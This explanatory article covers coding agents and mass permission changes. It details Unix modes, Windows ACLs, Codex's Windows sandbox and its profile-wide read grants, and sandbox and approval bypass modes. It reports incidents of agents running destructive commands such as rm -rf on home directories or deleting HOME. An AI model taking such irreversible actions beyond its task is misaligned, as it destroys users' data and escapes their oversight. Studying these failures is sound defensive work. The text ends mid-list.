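# Coding agents and mass changes to file permissions: how they happen, how to repair them and how to prevent them

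## What are file permissions, and how can a coding agent change them?

File permissions specify which accounts on a computer may read, change or run each file or folder. The operating system checks them whenever a program tries to do any of these things. They keep users of a shared computer out of each other's documents and protect system files from ordinary programs. A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are well-known examples.

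People could already wreck the permissions on a machine with one careless command. Coding agents can now run such a command too, often without anyone reading it first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, points out that an agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and shell commands with the privileges of the user who started it. By default, then, the agent's commands can change anything that user can change.

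### The agent loop

A language model produces text. On its own it "can only propose shell commands", as OpenAI puts it in a post on giving models a computer environment, and some other program has to run them. That program is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools.
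2. The model answers with a final message or with a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run ls and report the output".
3. The harness runs the tool call and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and answers again. The cycle ends when it sends a message instead of a tool call.

The harness may ask the user for approval between the second and third steps. One request can lead to hundreds of passes through the cycle. The closing message is only the model's summary. A user who reads Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for", can't tell from it whether any other files changed along the way.

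Coding agents work with files through built-in file tools and a shell tool. The built-in tools perform fixed operations such as reading a file, replacing a passage or searching a folder. The harness contains their code, so it can check each path against a policy before it acts. The shell tool accepts any command that a person could type into a terminal. In Codex, its main inputs are the command, a working directory and a time limit. None of the built-in file tools that Zhong and colleagues list for six major harnesses changes permissions. An agent therefore normally changes permissions through the shell, where the path policies on the built-in tools do not apply.

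Users can also connect outside programs, called MCP servers, that give the model more tools. According to Bolin, Codex does not sandbox those tools and leaves each server to enforce its own limits.

### Unix: owners and mode bits

On Linux and macOS, every file has an owner and a group. Its permissions specify separately whether the owner, members of the group, and everyone else can read, write or execute it. These permissions are recorded in the file's mode, whose yes-or-no settings are called mode bits. The `chmod` command changes these bits.

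Programmers usually write a mode as an octal number. Linux man-pages' *chmod(2)* lists the value of each bit: 0400 for read by owner, 0200 for write by owner and 0100 for execute by owner, with 0040, 0020 and 0010 for the group and 0004, 0002 and 0001 for others. Adding the values gives the mode, so 0644 is 0400 + 0200 + 0040 + 0004. Reading the last three digits one at a time is quicker, with each digit the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute.

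| Mode | Owner | Group | Others | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0644 | 6 = read, write | 4 = read | 4 = read | Document or source file |
| 0600 | 6 = read, write | 0 = nothing | 0 = nothing | Private key |
| 0755 | 7 = read, write, execute | 5 = read, execute | 5 = read, execute | Program or directory |

The leading digit holds three special bits. One of them, set-user-ID (04000), makes a program run with the rights of the file's owner instead of those of whoever starts it, so setting it by accident is dangerous.

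The letters have different meanings on a directory. According to GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits*, read permission lets users list the directory's contents, write permission lets them create and remove files in it, and execute permission lets them access the files inside. Deleting a file therefore depends on the directory's permissions, so users can often delete a file they aren't allowed to edit. Removing a directory's execute permission blocks access to everything beneath it, even though the files inside haven't changed.

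A recursive `chmod`, written `chmod -R`, starts at one directory and applies the same change to everything below it. Very few modes suit both a directory and a document, and this is where the trouble begins. Three cases show the range:

- `chmod -R 644 project` removes the execute bit from the `project` directory itself. For an ordinary user the command then fails on the contents, because it can no longer reach them. The user sees a folder full of files and cannot open any of them.
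- `chmod -R 755 ~`, where the tilde stands for the home directory, can run to the end without an error. Every document becomes executable, and a private key that had mode 0600 becomes readable by every account on the machine.
- `chmod -R 777 ~` goes further and lets every account rewrite those files as well. People reach for 777 because it makes "permission denied" errors disappear.

The capital letter X in `chmod` is a partial remedy. As GNU's *Conditional Executability* explains, X adds execute permission only to directories and to files that already had it for someone. `chmod -R a+X` can therefore make directories accessible again without making every text file executable. It does not remove read permission from a key that became readable. The system does not keep the old mode, so after `chmod -R 755`, a file that used to be 0600 has the same mode as one that used to be 0644.

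### Windows: access control lists

Windows uses access control lists (ACLs) where Unix uses mode bits. On a computer belonging to a user named Ana, for example, the folder `C:\Users\Ana\Projects` has an ACL made up of access control entries (ACEs). Each ACE allows or denies one identity certain rights, such as reading, writing, deleting or changing permissions, and specifies whether the folder's contents inherit the entry.

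Windows stores the identity as a security identifier (SID). Ana's account has a long SID that begins S-1-5-21, and the group Everyone always has S-1-1-0. The properties window shows names instead of SIDs where it can. If an account has been deleted, its entry stays in the list but shows only the SID.

Suppose the ACL on `Projects` contains one entry that gives Ana full control and applies to "this folder, subfolders and files". When Ana creates `notes.txt` there, Windows copies the entry into the new file's ACL and marks the copy as inherited. If an installer then adds an entry to `Projects` with the same scope that lets a group called Builders modify files, Windows copies it into the ACLs of the existing files and subfolders too. In a folder of 40,000 files, that one new entry changes 40,000 ACLs. The copying stops at any subfolder where inheritance is turned off. Removing the entry from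 `Projects` also removes the inherited copies, but not an entry that a program wrote directly onto a child file.

A recursive `chmod` with an octal mode overwrites each file's old mode, and something often stops working soon afterwards. Adding an "allow" entry to an access control list leaves the old entries in place, so Ana can still open all her files, but now another identity can too. Because nothing fails, she has little reason to look at the list.

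Broad entries can also weaken protections that depend on them. OpenAI's *Windows*, the guide to running Codex on that system, tells users that Codex may warn about folders writable by Everyone, because the permissions there are too loose for its sandbox to protect the folders fully. (A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a process and its child processes can read, write or reach over the network.)

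### Which changes need administrator rights

Most of the damage described so far needs no special rights. On Linux, a process can change a file's mode if it runs as the file's owner, and users own nearly everything in their home directories. An ordinary account can't change the mode of a system directory such as `/etc`. Only a privileged process can change a file's owner, according to the Linux man-pages' *chown(2)*, though an owner can change the file's group to another group they belong to. Similarly, Windows users can rewrite the ACLs on files they own, but they normally need administrator rights to create an account, change firewall rules or alter the permissions on system folders.

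On Linux and macOS, `sudo` runs a single command as another user, by default the administrator account, root, if the machine's configuration permits it. On Linux, root has a set of exemptions called capabilities. The manual page hosted by Arch Linux lists the ones that matter here: CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE bypasses the checks on reading, writing and executing, CAP_FOWNER bypasses the ownership check in `chmod`, and CAP_CHOWN allows any change of owner. A mistaken recursive `chmod` run with `sudo` can therefore change permissions across the whole system, not just in the home directory. `sudo` usually requires a password, but on many machines one entry remains valid for some minutes, and some machines never require one. On such machines, an agent's command may run as root without a new decision by the user.

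Windows handles this with an elevation prompt, part of a feature called User Account Control (UAC). Even an administrator's programs normally start with reduced rights. When a program requests more, Windows dims the screen and shows the prompt. An administrator clicks to approve, and anyone else must enter an administrator's credentials. The approval covers that program and usually every program it launches, but the prompt does not list what they will do. If someone opens a harness from an elevated terminal, every command it runs for the model gets those rights without another prompt.

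According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code on Linux and macOS refuses to start in its least restricted mode as root or under `sudo` unless it detects a recognised sandbox. The documented check runs at start-up, so it doesn't guarantee that Claude Code will block a later command that begins with `sudo`.

### Full access mode

The sandbox limits what an agent's command can access when it runs, and a separate approval policy determines when the harness must stop and ask for approval. Full access mode turns off both.

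OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines full access in Codex as the sandbox setting `danger-full-access` together with the approval policy `never`. The single option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` has the same effect. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives its alias as `--yolo` and marks it "not recommended". The policy `never` does not give full access by itself, because it works with every sandbox setting, including read-only. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, in which the built-in profile `:danger-full-access` removes the local sandbox restrictions.

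An older Codex option, `--full-auto`, sounds similar but was much narrower, because it let the agent write only to the project folder and temporary directories. OpenAI's page paired it with approval on request, but *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that it had no approval step and that Codex has since removed it. Both accounts say the sandbox stayed on.

Claude Code's nearest equivalent is `bypassPermissions`, which disables permission prompts and safety checks so that tool calls run immediately. Anthropic treats the sandbox for shell commands as a separate layer, so this mode gives full access only where no sandbox is active. A few prompts remain even then. One covers the deletion of critical paths such as the home directory, but its check looks for `rm` and `rmdir`, so it does not catch a recursive `chmod` on the same directory. Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual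 starting mode in interactive terminal sessions, also shows few prompts, but a second model reviews many actions before they run.

Full access mode removes the limits that the harness would have added, but it does not give the agent administrator rights. Commands still run with the rights of the account that started them, which are enough to change file permissions throughout a home directory.

### Three sources of change

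If permissions change during a session with an agent, the cause may be a command that the model generated. After a "permission denied" error, the model proposes `chmod -R 777` on the project or a larger part of the file system, and the harness runs it. The user can then find the command in the session's record.

The change may also come from a script that the command runs. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, Rust's ordinary build command, on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key and alters the configuration of the user's shell. An approval prompt would have shown only the build command, and the model can't see those effects any better than the user can. An install script that accidentally runs `chmod` on the wrong files would go unseen in the same way. Such scripts run with the same account's rights as the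 command. In Codex they also run inside the command's sandbox, if one is active, because OpenAI applies the sandbox to every process that a command spawns.

The harness's own setup program can also change permissions, without the model proposing anything. Codex's preferred sandbox on Windows, which OpenAI calls `elevated`, needs dedicated low-privilege user accounts, file permission boundaries, firewall rules and local policy changes. A setup program makes these changes after an administrator approves the elevation prompt. The fallback sandbox, `unelevated`, doesn't use separate accounts but still relies on ACLs for its boundaries. Setup has to change the machine before the sandbox can work, so the sandbox cannot restrict those changes, and they may not appear among the commands in any conversation. OpenAI directs users with setup problems to a separate file, `sandbox.log`. In the best-documented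 mass permission change so far, Codex's Windows setup granted permissions across user profiles.

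## What happened when Codex's Windows sandbox changed permissions across user profiles?

The setup program for Codex's stronger Windows sandbox creates two local accounts. In early versions, it also gave those accounts read access to the whole profile of the person who ran it. OpenAI did this deliberately so that the agent's commands, which were to run under those accounts, could read whatever the user could read. Some users then found that SSH rejected their keys, that unrelated applications failed, or that the new permission entries remained after they removed Codex. The setup program made these changes itself; they did not come from a model's output or from full access mode.

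### Why OpenAI built its own sandbox

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when the engineer David Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turn on full access mode. macOS and Linux come with tools that can confine a command and any processes it starts. Wiesen looked at three Windows features that might do the same and rejected all of them.

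AppContainer is the native Windows sandbox for applications. It provides strong isolation, but it suits programs whose access needs are known in advance to their developers. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else a task requires, so nobody could list beforehand everything it will need to access.

Windows Sandbox starts a virtual machine with a clean desktop and discards it when the session ends, but Codex has to work on the user's real project with the tools already installed on their computer. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

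The last candidate was Mandatory Integrity Control, which labels processes and files as low, medium or high. A process can't write to a file with a higher label than its own, even if the file's access control list would allow it. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at low integrity and relabelled the project folder to match, but every other low-integrity process could then have written to the project too.

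Wiesen preferred access control lists, although using them also meant changing real files on the user's machine. He reasoned that entries for one sandbox identity were easier to contain than a label that applies to every process at a given level.

### How the sandbox limits writes

A program can create a synthetic SID, which belongs to no person or group, and use it in an access control list like any other SID. Wiesen's first prototype, now the `unelevated` sandbox, created one called `sandbox-write`. Setup allowed this SID to write, execute and delete in the project folder and any other folder the user had listed as writable. It also denied the SID write access to the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders, which hold version history and agent settings.

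Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token. A token is the Windows record of a running program's identity and privileges. With this type, Windows allows a write only if the user's account has permission and at least one SID on a list inside the token does too. Codex puts `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone on that list.

Suppose Ana runs Codex in `C:\Users\Ana\Projects\app`, with ordinary permissions on her files:

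| What a command tries to change | Ana's account | SIDs on the token's list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main.py` in the project | Allowed | `sandbox-write` allowed | Write succeeds |
| `.git\config` in the project | Allowed | `sandbox-write` denied | Write fails |
| `C:\Users\Ana\Documents\letter.docx` | Allowed | None allowed | Write fails |
| A file elsewhere that Everyone can write to | Allowed | Everyone allowed | Write succeeds |

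OpenAI knew about the gap in the last row. Its request for testers, *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, called the sandbox "highly experimental" and named this gap as the biggest caveat. *Commit Graph*, OpenAI's dated list of changes to the sandbox's code, records the fix on 20 November 2025, when the sandbox began adding "deny" entries for its own SIDs to folders that Everyone could write to. Windows checks those before the "allow" entries, so the write fails. This change meant that the sandbox was editing permissions outside the project even before it had accounts of its own.

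A write-restricted token adds no second check to reads, so Ana's commands could read whatever Ana could. The prototype therefore needed no permission entries for reading on her profile.

### Why blocking the network required two accounts

The prototype was much weaker at keeping commands off the network. Codex set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and made Git fail when it tried to connect over SSH. It also placed dummy copies of `ssh` and `scp` where the shell would find them first. A program could bypass these measures by opening its own connection. Wiesen describes the protection as "advisory" because malicious code could easily get around it and harmless programs would sometimes do so by accident.

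Windows Firewall could block the traffic properly, but creating the rules generally takes administrator rights, and no rule could single out Codex and the processes it starts. The firewall can't match a synthetic SID in a token. A rule for `codex.exe` would miss the Git and Python processes that Codex starts, a rule for `python.exe` would also block Python programs that Ana runs herself, and a rule for Ana's account would block her own traffic too.

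The commands needed a separate account, so OpenAI accepted that setup would require administrator rights. The `elevated` sandbox creates two accounts, and the firewall blocks outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`. Commands still run with a write-restricted token, but it now belongs to one of these accounts instead of to Ana.

Codex runs as Ana and couldn't reliably launch a process with another account's restricted token from her account. It now logs in to the sandbox account and uses it to run a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, which creates the restricted token and launches the command.

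### Why the accounts needed access to the profile

By default, Windows users can't read one another's profiles. Windows treated `CodexSandboxOffline` as another user, so a command running under that account couldn't read a settings file in `C:\Users\Ana`. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to have the same read access as the real user, so setup added read permission wherever the new accounts might lack it. Wiesen's examples are the user's profile, `C:\Windows\`, the two `Program Files` folders and `C:\ProgramData\`.

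These entries can take a long time to apply. Wiesen says setup adds them in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI introduced a long-running helper process for this on 17 December 2025. Ana could therefore be working in Codex while the helper was still changing access control lists in her profile.

The grants exposed less than an entry for Everyone would have. They went to low-privilege accounts that exist only for Codex, and commands in the `unelevated` sandbox could already read the same files Ana could. But just having another reader on the list was a problem for SSH.

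### When OpenAI made the changes

The dates below come from OpenAI's list of changes, except the last. That one comes from OpenAI's *windows-sandbox-rs*, a copy of the sandbox's code folder that includes the message for its latest change.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | OpenAI adds an opt-in alpha version of the Windows sandbox, without separate accounts |
| 9–12 December 2025 | The elevated sandbox arrives in four parts; the accounts, their permissions and the firewall rules come on 10 December |
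| 2 January 2026 | Setup starts granting access to a group of sandbox users instead of to each account |
| 5 January 2026 | Codex begins hiding the two accounts |
| 8 January 2026 | Codex offers the elevated setup at start-up or when the user selects agent mode |
| 11 February 2026 | OpenAI moves the sandbox out of the experimental settings and labels the elevated version "default" |
| 26 February 2026 | Setup stops adding read entries to `.ssh` and nine other folders |
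| By 19 April 2026 | Setup stops granting access to the profile's top folder; it also skips folders named in the user's SSH configuration |

Press accounts give a different order of events. Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* says that Codex had no Windows sandbox until a launch in March 2026, and that the separate offline and online accounts were part of a later redesign. But the code already contained both accounts in December, and the complaint that Gadget Hacks presents as a response to the March version dates from February. The March launch was probably that of the Windows desktop app, since Gadget Hacks cites OpenAI's announcement of that app. Command-line users could try the sandbox months earlier.

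In *best effort to "hide" Sandbox users*, the developer iceweasel-oai (2026) explains that the elevated sandbox needs the two accounts and that the January change tries to hide them. It sets a registry value that keeps them off the Windows sign-in screen and marks their profile folders as hidden system folders, which File Explorer doesn't normally show. There is a good reason to keep the accounts off the sign-in screen, since nobody is supposed to sign in to them, but the change also made users less likely to notice that setup had added them.

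The Codex sandbox accounts are visible to users. Pureinfotech's *What is the CodexSandboxUser account on Windows 11?*, a guide for people who find an unfamiliar account, directs readers to the "Other users" page in Settings.

### What users reported

#### SSH refused its keys

Programmers use SSH to log in to remote machines and often to upload code, and a private key on their own machine proves who they are. OpenSSH, the usual SSH program, checks who else can read the key. After setup gave the sandbox accounts read access to the `.ssh` folder, OpenSSH could refuse to use the keys inside it.

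Users described this in issue 12226 on the Codex project's GitHub tracker, opened in February 2026. OpenAI cited the issue in its fix of 26 February and confirmed the cause, explaining that OpenSSH reports a problem if any other user can read SSH keys. The key itself was unchanged, and the problem was a permission entry that was meant to be harmless.

How far the grants reached is less certain. Gadget Hacks reports that they covered `C:\Users\` and all its subfolders, and that some users found them on entire secondary drives. The only user profile included in Wiesen's list and the February code is that of the person using Codex. The code also adds the folder in which Codex runs a command, so a user who started Codex at the top of drive D could have added that whole drive. This would explain the reports, but it is an inference from the code.

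#### Vivaldi and Cricut Design Space failed

One user in the same thread blamed Codex's entries for two more failures. The Vivaldi browser had trouble with copy-protected media, and Cricut Design Space, a program for craft cutting machines, couldn't start some of its own processes. According to Gadget Hacks, reinstalling the applications didn't fix the problems, which went away only after someone removed the Codex entries by hand.

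That is fairly good evidence that the entries were involved. It doesn't show how they caused the failures, and OpenAI's confirmation covers only SSH.

#### Entries and accounts remained after uninstalling

Users in the thread also found leftover SIDs throughout their files after uninstalling Codex. According to Pureinfotech, the accounts can remain too and are safe to delete once Codex is gone, but Codex may recreate them if it is still installed.

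The code history fits these reports. OpenAI lists 48 changes between 30 October 2025 and 4 March 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions removing the accounts or their entries when a user uninstalls Codex. On 13 January, OpenAI raised the setup's version number so that setup would run again for people testing the sandbox, partly because the permissions no longer matched what it intended. A user who had cleaned up by hand but kept Codex could have seen entries return after such an update.

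However, Codex may still be using a bare SID that appears in the properties window. Synthetic SIDs have no account name to display, so they can look abandoned. Since 3 February 2026, each project has had its own synthetic SID, so someone with many projects may find many of them.

Reinstalling Codex doesn't necessarily repair a broken setup. In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable*, a user reports that even the simplest sandboxed command failed before it started. The user restarted Codex, ran the Windows repair tool, and fully uninstalled and reinstalled the program, but the error persisted. The sandbox group existed and both accounts were enabled. It is unclear from the report whether old permissions caused the failure.

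#### Project folders changed owner

In April 2026, another user found that hundreds of files and folders in a project belonged to `CodexSandboxOffline`. Codex could no longer edit files there from inside the sandbox. Its log showed that Windows had denied access when setup tried to add a write entry to one of the folders. Restarting the computer and changing editors didn't help. The user got the project working again by taking back ownership from an administrator's terminal. A different user described a similar problem in August and solved it after someone pointed out the April report.

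The first user suspected, without proof, that a dropped connection or an update had interrupted setup and left the project half changed. A simpler possibility is that the sandbox account owned a folder because one of the agent's commands had created it. Windows normally makes the account that creates a file its owner, and the agent's commands run as `CodexSandboxOffline`. If setup later ran without administrator rights, it might have been unable to change the permissions on that folder. This explanation also fits the log, but nobody has confirmed either one.

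The edits that failed in the sandbox succeeded at once in full access mode, because commands there run as the user. The fault therefore gave people a practical reason to turn the sandbox off.

#### Temporary profiles piled up

On 7 May 2026, a user opened issue 21455, reporting roughly 170 leftover temporary profile folders under `C:\Users`. Windows creates a temporary profile when it can't load an account's normal one. The user named Codex's setup program, its command runner and both sandbox accounts as the components involved. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by a language model, quotes the report.

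The user guessed that the folders came from repeated attempts to set up the sandbox, failed logins, and profiles that Windows had not unloaded properly. The issue was still open when Machine Herald published its article on 16 May. These guesses are plausible because Codex logs in to a sandbox account whenever it starts the command runner, and a login that failed to load the profile could leave another folder each time. The folders add clutter under `C:\Users` but, unlike the read grants, don't alter the permissions on the user's own documents.

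### Similar reports about Google's Antigravity

A user of Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent, reported a similar problem in *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*. The user, on Windows 11 with version 2.0.4, found that Antigravity repeatedly left orphaned SIDs in access control lists. The agent's sandboxed terminal then couldn't run even trivial commands. Eventually Discord and other applications built on the Electron framework froze or wouldn't start. They worked again after the user removed the SIDs by hand.

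The complaint refers to AppContainer SIDs as well as account SIDs. Wiesen rejected AppContainer, but a program running in one also needs permission entries on the files it uses, and something has to remove them afterwards. A sandbox with a different design from Codex's may therefore still have this kind of problem.

Electron contains Chromium, the browser engine that Vivaldi also uses. Chromium has its own sandbox on Windows, and unexpected permission entries might interfere with it. So far, the only evidence against Antigravity is one user's diagnosis, and neither complaint identifies the entry that stopped an application or explains why it did.

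### What OpenAI told users

According to Gadget Hacks, OpenAI replied in the February thread that broad read access was unlikely to change soon. Anyone who objected could switch to the `unelevated` sandbox by editing the configuration file. Several people answered that OpenAI had understated the problem. They worried about how much of the machine the agent could see, and they had no clean way to undo the changes.

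OpenAI allowed broad read access because development tools read settings and libraries from many places, and it wanted them to work in the sandbox as they did outside it. The Windows sandbox also couldn't yet enforce narrower read access. OpenAI had added a way to specify such limits in Codex's policies on 11 February, but the Windows sandbox returned an error if a policy used them.

The suggested alternative, the `unelevated` sandbox, avoided the read grants because it runs commands as the user, so no second account needs access to the profile. It still adds entries to project folders, and it brings back the weak network protection that led OpenAI to create the accounts. OpenAI tells users to choose `elevated` whenever both versions work.

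Users had to agree to the elevated setup. From January, Codex asked them to approve it and offered the weaker sandbox if they declined or if setup failed. From 11 February, they could use the elevated sandbox, use the older one or quit. Windows then showed its usual elevation prompt.

Users can agree to a sandbox without knowing that it will edit the permissions on their profile. In early June 2026, OpenAI's Windows guide named the general kinds of change that setup makes, but it did not mention read grants across the profile or explain how to remove the accounts and permission entries after uninstalling. Pureinfotech supports the use of separate accounts but argues that Codex should explain them during setup. It suggests that a short notice would answer many of users' questions.

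### What the fixes changed

The first fix came in the same month as the complaint. OpenAI's *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, the change of 26 February, replaced the single grant on the profile with separate grants on the items directly inside it. The program lists everything at the top level of the profile and leaves out ten names:

- `.ssh`, `.gnupg` and `.pki`, which can hold keys and certificates;
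- `.aws`, `.azure`, `.kube`, `.docker` and `.terraform.d`, which belong to cloud and deployment tools;
- `.config` and `.npm`, which hold settings and data for various programs.

This left several ways for the sandbox accounts to gain access to those folders. If the program couldn't list the contents of the profile, it went back to granting access to the whole profile. OpenAI wrote an automated test for that behaviour, so it was deliberate. The fallback was probably rare, because a program can usually list its own user's profile. When it did run, it restored the broad access that the fix was meant to end. Granting nothing would have been safer for the keys, though some commands would have failed.

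Starting Codex in the home directory had the same effect, because the code still added the working folder to the list, and that folder was the profile itself.

The fix also contained no code to remove old permission entries. If setup had already put an inheritable entry on the profile, `.ssh` could keep its inherited copy until someone removed the original.

The list was also short and matched only exact names, so it covered `.npm` but not `.npmrc`, a file that may contain a password or token for publishing software. It didn't include `AppData`, where most Windows applications keep their settings.

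In April, OpenAI addressed the permission grant on the profile itself, which the developer called "the broadest bad grant". Setup now removes the profile's top folder from the lists of readable and writable locations, so starting Codex in the home directory should no longer give the sandbox accounts access to the whole profile.

A second change in April protects SSH files that people keep outside `.ssh`. Setup reads the user's SSH configuration and follows any references to other configuration files. If it finds a key at `~/.keys/devbox`, for example, it excludes the entire `.keys` folder. The rule also covers certificates, lists of known servers and several other SSH files. Setup always excludes the top-level folder in the profile, so a key in a subfolder of `Documents` would exclude all of `Documents`. Commands might then fail to read ordinary files there, but the keys would keep their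 original permissions.

Gadget Hacks wrote in the spring that nobody had confirmed narrower read access or protection for SSH keys. The code shows that OpenAI had made progress on both, but OpenAI had not limited reads to the project, and the sandbox could still be granted access to most ordinary folders in the profile.

### How Codex behaves in late 2026

Users can now limit the elevated sandbox to reading chosen folders and the one where a command runs, an option OpenAI added in *feat: support restricted ReadOnlyAccess in elevated Windows sandbox*. Judging by its number in the project's sequence, this change came between the March and April ones. OpenAI has since extended its newer permission profiles to native Windows. If a command can't read a folder it needs, the user can grant access with `/sandbox-add-read-dir`.

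Codex can also block reads of particular paths. On Windows it does this by adding further access control entries that deny the sandbox accounts read access. OpenAI added code to update these entries when the policy changes so that old ones don't accumulate. This is an improvement on the first version's cleanup, but it only applies to these deny entries.

OpenAI is also testing a different Windows sandbox. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one developer's contributions, lists changes in September that add a system called MXC. MXC is presumably Microsoft Execution Containers, which Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced in June as part of a set of security tools built into Windows. When Wiesen designed the Codex sandbox, he found no single Windows feature that suited a coding agent, and MXC may be an attempt to provide one.

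MXC was still optional on 22 September. Users could select it by name or turn on a setting, off by default, that preferred it where Windows supported it. When MXC was selected, Codex skipped the setup prompts for the older sandboxes. Users who did neither still got the `elevated` or `unelevated` sandbox, although the developer already called both "legacy". None of the September changes that Navigara describes removes the accounts or entries that an earlier setup left on the machine.

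## How does an agent come to run a destructive command on a whole home directory?

Most of the cases with a known cause involve an ordinary command and the wrong path. For example, an agent tries to delete a test folder but runs the command on the user's whole home directory instead. Nearly all the documented cases are deletions, but they also help explain how permission changes go wrong, because `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files, gets its paths from the shell in the same way as `chmod`.

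The shell reads a command line and starts the programs it names, but first it replaces certain pieces of text, a step called expansion. A `~` at the start of a word becomes the path of the home directory, and `$NAME` becomes the value of the variable `NAME`. The program receives only the result, so `chmod` can't distinguish a `/home/ana` that someone typed on purpose from one that the shell produced.

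### A tilde that becomes the home directory

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac. Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, writes that the user had asked for a clean-up of packages in an old repository. Claude Code ran this:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The options make `rm` delete folders and their contents without confirmation. The first three folders fit the request, but the fourth is the home directory. The user lost their documents and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in.

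Claude found the exact command in the user's log, in a reply quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who collects such cases on his blog. Nobody has established why the model added `~/`. Docker guesses that it took "clean up" to include the home directory or copied a pattern from its training data. `rm -rf ~` would have done the same damage, although Docker also blames the trailing slash.

Issue 12637 on Claude Code's tracker, reported on 28 November 2025, describes another way this can happen. Claude Code had created a folder named `~`, which can happen when a command puts the tilde in quotation marks, because the shell doesn't expand a quoted tilde. When the agent later tried to remove the folder, it ran `rm -rf ~` without quotation marks, and the shell expanded the tilde to the path of the home directory. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the right folder. A `chmod -R 755 ~` meant for that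 folder would also have been applied to the home directory instead.

Without quotation marks, the shell also splits a path at its spaces. Someone who types `rm -rf ~/Documents old` to delete a folder named `Documents old` deletes `~/Documents` instead. One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied describes a command with malformed quoting that wiped an entire drive.

### An empty variable

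Suppose Ana is working on Linux and her build can't write to its output folder. The agent decides to open up the folder and runs this invented command:

`chmod -R 777 "$BUILD_DIR/"`

In `chmod -R 777 $BUILD_DIR/`, `BUILD_DIR` should contain `/home/ana/app/build`. If it is empty, the shell replaces it with nothing and the command becomes `chmod -R 777 /`, which covers the whole machine.

A variable can be empty because the agent misspelled its name or because the file that defines it didn't load. A harness may also start a new shell for each tool call, so a variable set in one call no longer exists in the next. By default, the shell doesn't treat a missing variable as an error.

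The result depends on how the command uses the variable:

| Command as written | Command with `BUILD_DIR` empty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `chmod -R 777 "$BUILD_DIR"` | `chmod -R 777 ""` | Error; nothing changes |
| `chmod -R 777 "$BUILD_DIR/"` | `chmod -R 777 /` | Starts at the top of the file system |
| `chmod -R 777 "$HOME/$BUILD_DIR"` | `chmod -R 777 /home/ana/` | Changes Ana's home directory |
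| `cd $BUILD_DIR && chmod -R 777 .` | `cd && chmod -R 777 .` | Changes Ana's home directory, because `cd` alone goes there |

Writing `"${BUILD_DIR:?}/"` instead makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is missing or empty. The more familiar safeguard, `set -u`, catches a missing variable but not an empty one.

If `chmod -R 777 /` runs without administrator rights, it continues after each refusal and changes whatever Ana owns:

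| Path | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `/`, `/etc`, `/usr` | root | Refused: "Operation not permitted" |
| `/root` | root | Refused; `chmod` usually can't look inside either |
| `/home/ben` | Ben | Refused |
| `/home/ana` and Ana's files in it | Ana | Mode becomes 0777 |
| Ana's files in `/tmp` | Ana | Mode becomes 0777 |

The command has changed permissions throughout Ana's home directory, so SSH will now refuse her private key, and any other account on the machine can edit her shell's start-up file. But the terminal fills with errors about system files and shows nothing about her home directory, because `chmod` prints nothing when it succeeds. A person or a model reading that output could easily conclude that the command had failed.

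If the command runs with `sudo`, it also changes system files, including `sudo` itself. `sudo` works only if its set-user-ID bit is on, and mode 777 clears that bit, so Ana can't use `sudo` to begin the repair.

A real deletion followed a similar pattern. On 21 October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the top of the file system on Ubuntu Linux, which he was running inside Windows. According to Docker, his logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, but all the user's files were gone. Wolak had left Claude Code's permission prompts on. Docker attributes the loss to a path that expanded further than Claude Code's checks detected, but doesn't say whether an empty variable was involved.

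GNU's `rm` refuses to delete `/` unless the user overrides the check, so `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"` stops with an error if `BUILD_DIR` is empty. But `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which the shell expands into a list of the top-level folders, and the check doesn't cover those. GNU's `chmod` has a similar check, `--preserve-root`, but it is off by default, so the same mistake can change permissions in cases where `rm` would stop.

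### A variable that changes its value

The variable `HOME` holds the path of the user's home directory, and many programs use it to find their settings. Developers sometimes point `HOME` at a temporary folder while testing a program, so that the program can't touch their real settings, and delete the folder afterwards.

In July 2026, several developers said that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files. The AI Incident Database collects coverage of the complaints. Matt Shumer, who runs the company OthersideAI, wrote that the model had "accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". Three days later, Bruno Lemos reported losing a database.

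Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, responded after the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Willison (2026) quotes his explanation. The deletions most commonly occurred when three things came together:

- The user had enabled full access mode and was running Codex without its sandbox and without auto review, a feature that checks high-risk actions and can reject them.
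- The model tried to override `HOME` to define a temporary directory.
- The model made "an honest mistake" and deleted `HOME` instead.
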